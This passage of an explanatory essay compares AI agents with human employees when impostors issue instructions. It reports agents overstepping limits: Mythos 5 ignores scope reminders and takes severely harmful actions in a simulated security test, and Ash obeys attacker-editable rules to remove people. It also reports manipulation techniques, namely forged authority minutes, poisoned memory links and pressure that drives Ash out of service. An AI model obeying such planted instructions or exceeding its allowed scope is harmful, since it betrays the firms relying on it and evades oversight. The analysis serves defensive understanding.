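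Both trials invited people to fool the agent, so they show which tricks can work but not how often real customers would try them. In the office trial, one of the most effective changes was making Claudius follow a fixed procedure of researching prices and delivery times before quoting them. A rule that only Andon Labs could change who was in charge, through a channel the journalists could not use, would probably have stopped the forged minutes from working.

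### Why a request for caution needs less proof

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, gives Claude three types of principal: Anthropic, the operators who build services with Claude, and the users of those services. Claude should assume that Anthropic is not part of the conversation unless it has evidence otherwise, and should distrust unverified claims to be writing for the company. If a user's message contains text that supposedly comes from Anthropic or the operator, Claude should be wary of trusting that text more than it would trust the user.

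Under Anthropic's constitution, instructions in emails, documents and search results count as information, and Claude need not obey them. By this standard, Long's minutes showed only that someone had written them. The newsroom trial did not test this version of the constitution, because Anthropic published it after the trial.

Under its constitution, Claude should be more cautious about instructions that remove limits than about instructions that add them. In the constitution's example, an operator allows Claude to swear, but text in the user's message, supposedly from the operator, tells it not to. Claude can comply without finding out who wrote the text, because it would stop swearing if the user asked.

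The difference follows from what a mistake would cost. Suppose obeying a genuine instruction is worth $100 to the firm, and obeying a false one costs $5,000. The agent should obey only if the instruction is at least 98% likely to be genuine (5,000 divided by 5,100). If obeying a false one costs only $1, a 1% probability is enough.

Demands that an agent do less can still cause harm. In another case that Shapira and colleagues describe, Ash had published researchers' names without their consent. One researcher rejected each of its apologies and demanded more, until Ash had deleted information from its memory, agreed to leave the server and stopped helping other people. Together, these demands put Ash out of service. The real Chris ended this with one message telling Ash that it could stay.

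An instruction can also be worded as a restriction but remove one. The forged minutes "suspended" Seymour's authority, which had kept prices up. An agent therefore has to consider what an instruction would do, however it is worded. Anthropic also acknowledges that excessive caution has downsides. The constitution describes intended behaviour but does not measure how often Claude achieves it.

### How an agent differs from an employee

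Ana and an agent can make some of the same mistakes, such as accepting a story that explains away every oddity or complying in order to be helpful. A check through a channel the impostor doesn't control protects either of them.

Ana remembers Martin wherever she talks to him, so a suspicious call on Monday would make her more careful with an email on Tuesday. Ash, however, lost its suspicions when it moved to another channel. An agent can keep notes, but someone else may be able to change them. Another researcher persuaded Ash to store a link to rules that the researcher could edit, and Ash later followed new rules that told it to remove people from the server.

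An agent's memory can also fail within a single task. When Anthropic reminded Mythos 5 that it could touch only the systems named in its task, the model stopped in 90% of replays if the reminder was the latest message, but in only 40% if the model had taken three more turns. An employee given the same reminder would probably remember it for longer.

Ana can also end a call. Ash announced more than a dozen times that it had finished responding, but it had no way to block messages and replied whenever someone new addressed it.

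An update can change an agent's normal behaviour overnight, which is the biggest difference for anyone who wants to learn that behaviour. In Anthropic's simulated version of the security test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, and its successor, Mythos 5.1, did so in 33%. Updates can also make behaviour worse. Anthropic left some exercises in respecting boundaries out of Mythos 5's training, partly because staff found the version without them more usable, and now considers that a mistake.

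Ana has worked with Martin for ten years and knows what he would and would not ask for. A firm that has watched its AI agent for a year may have to relearn what is normal for it after the next update. An alarm the day after that update could mean that someone has hijacked the agent or only that its developer has changed it.
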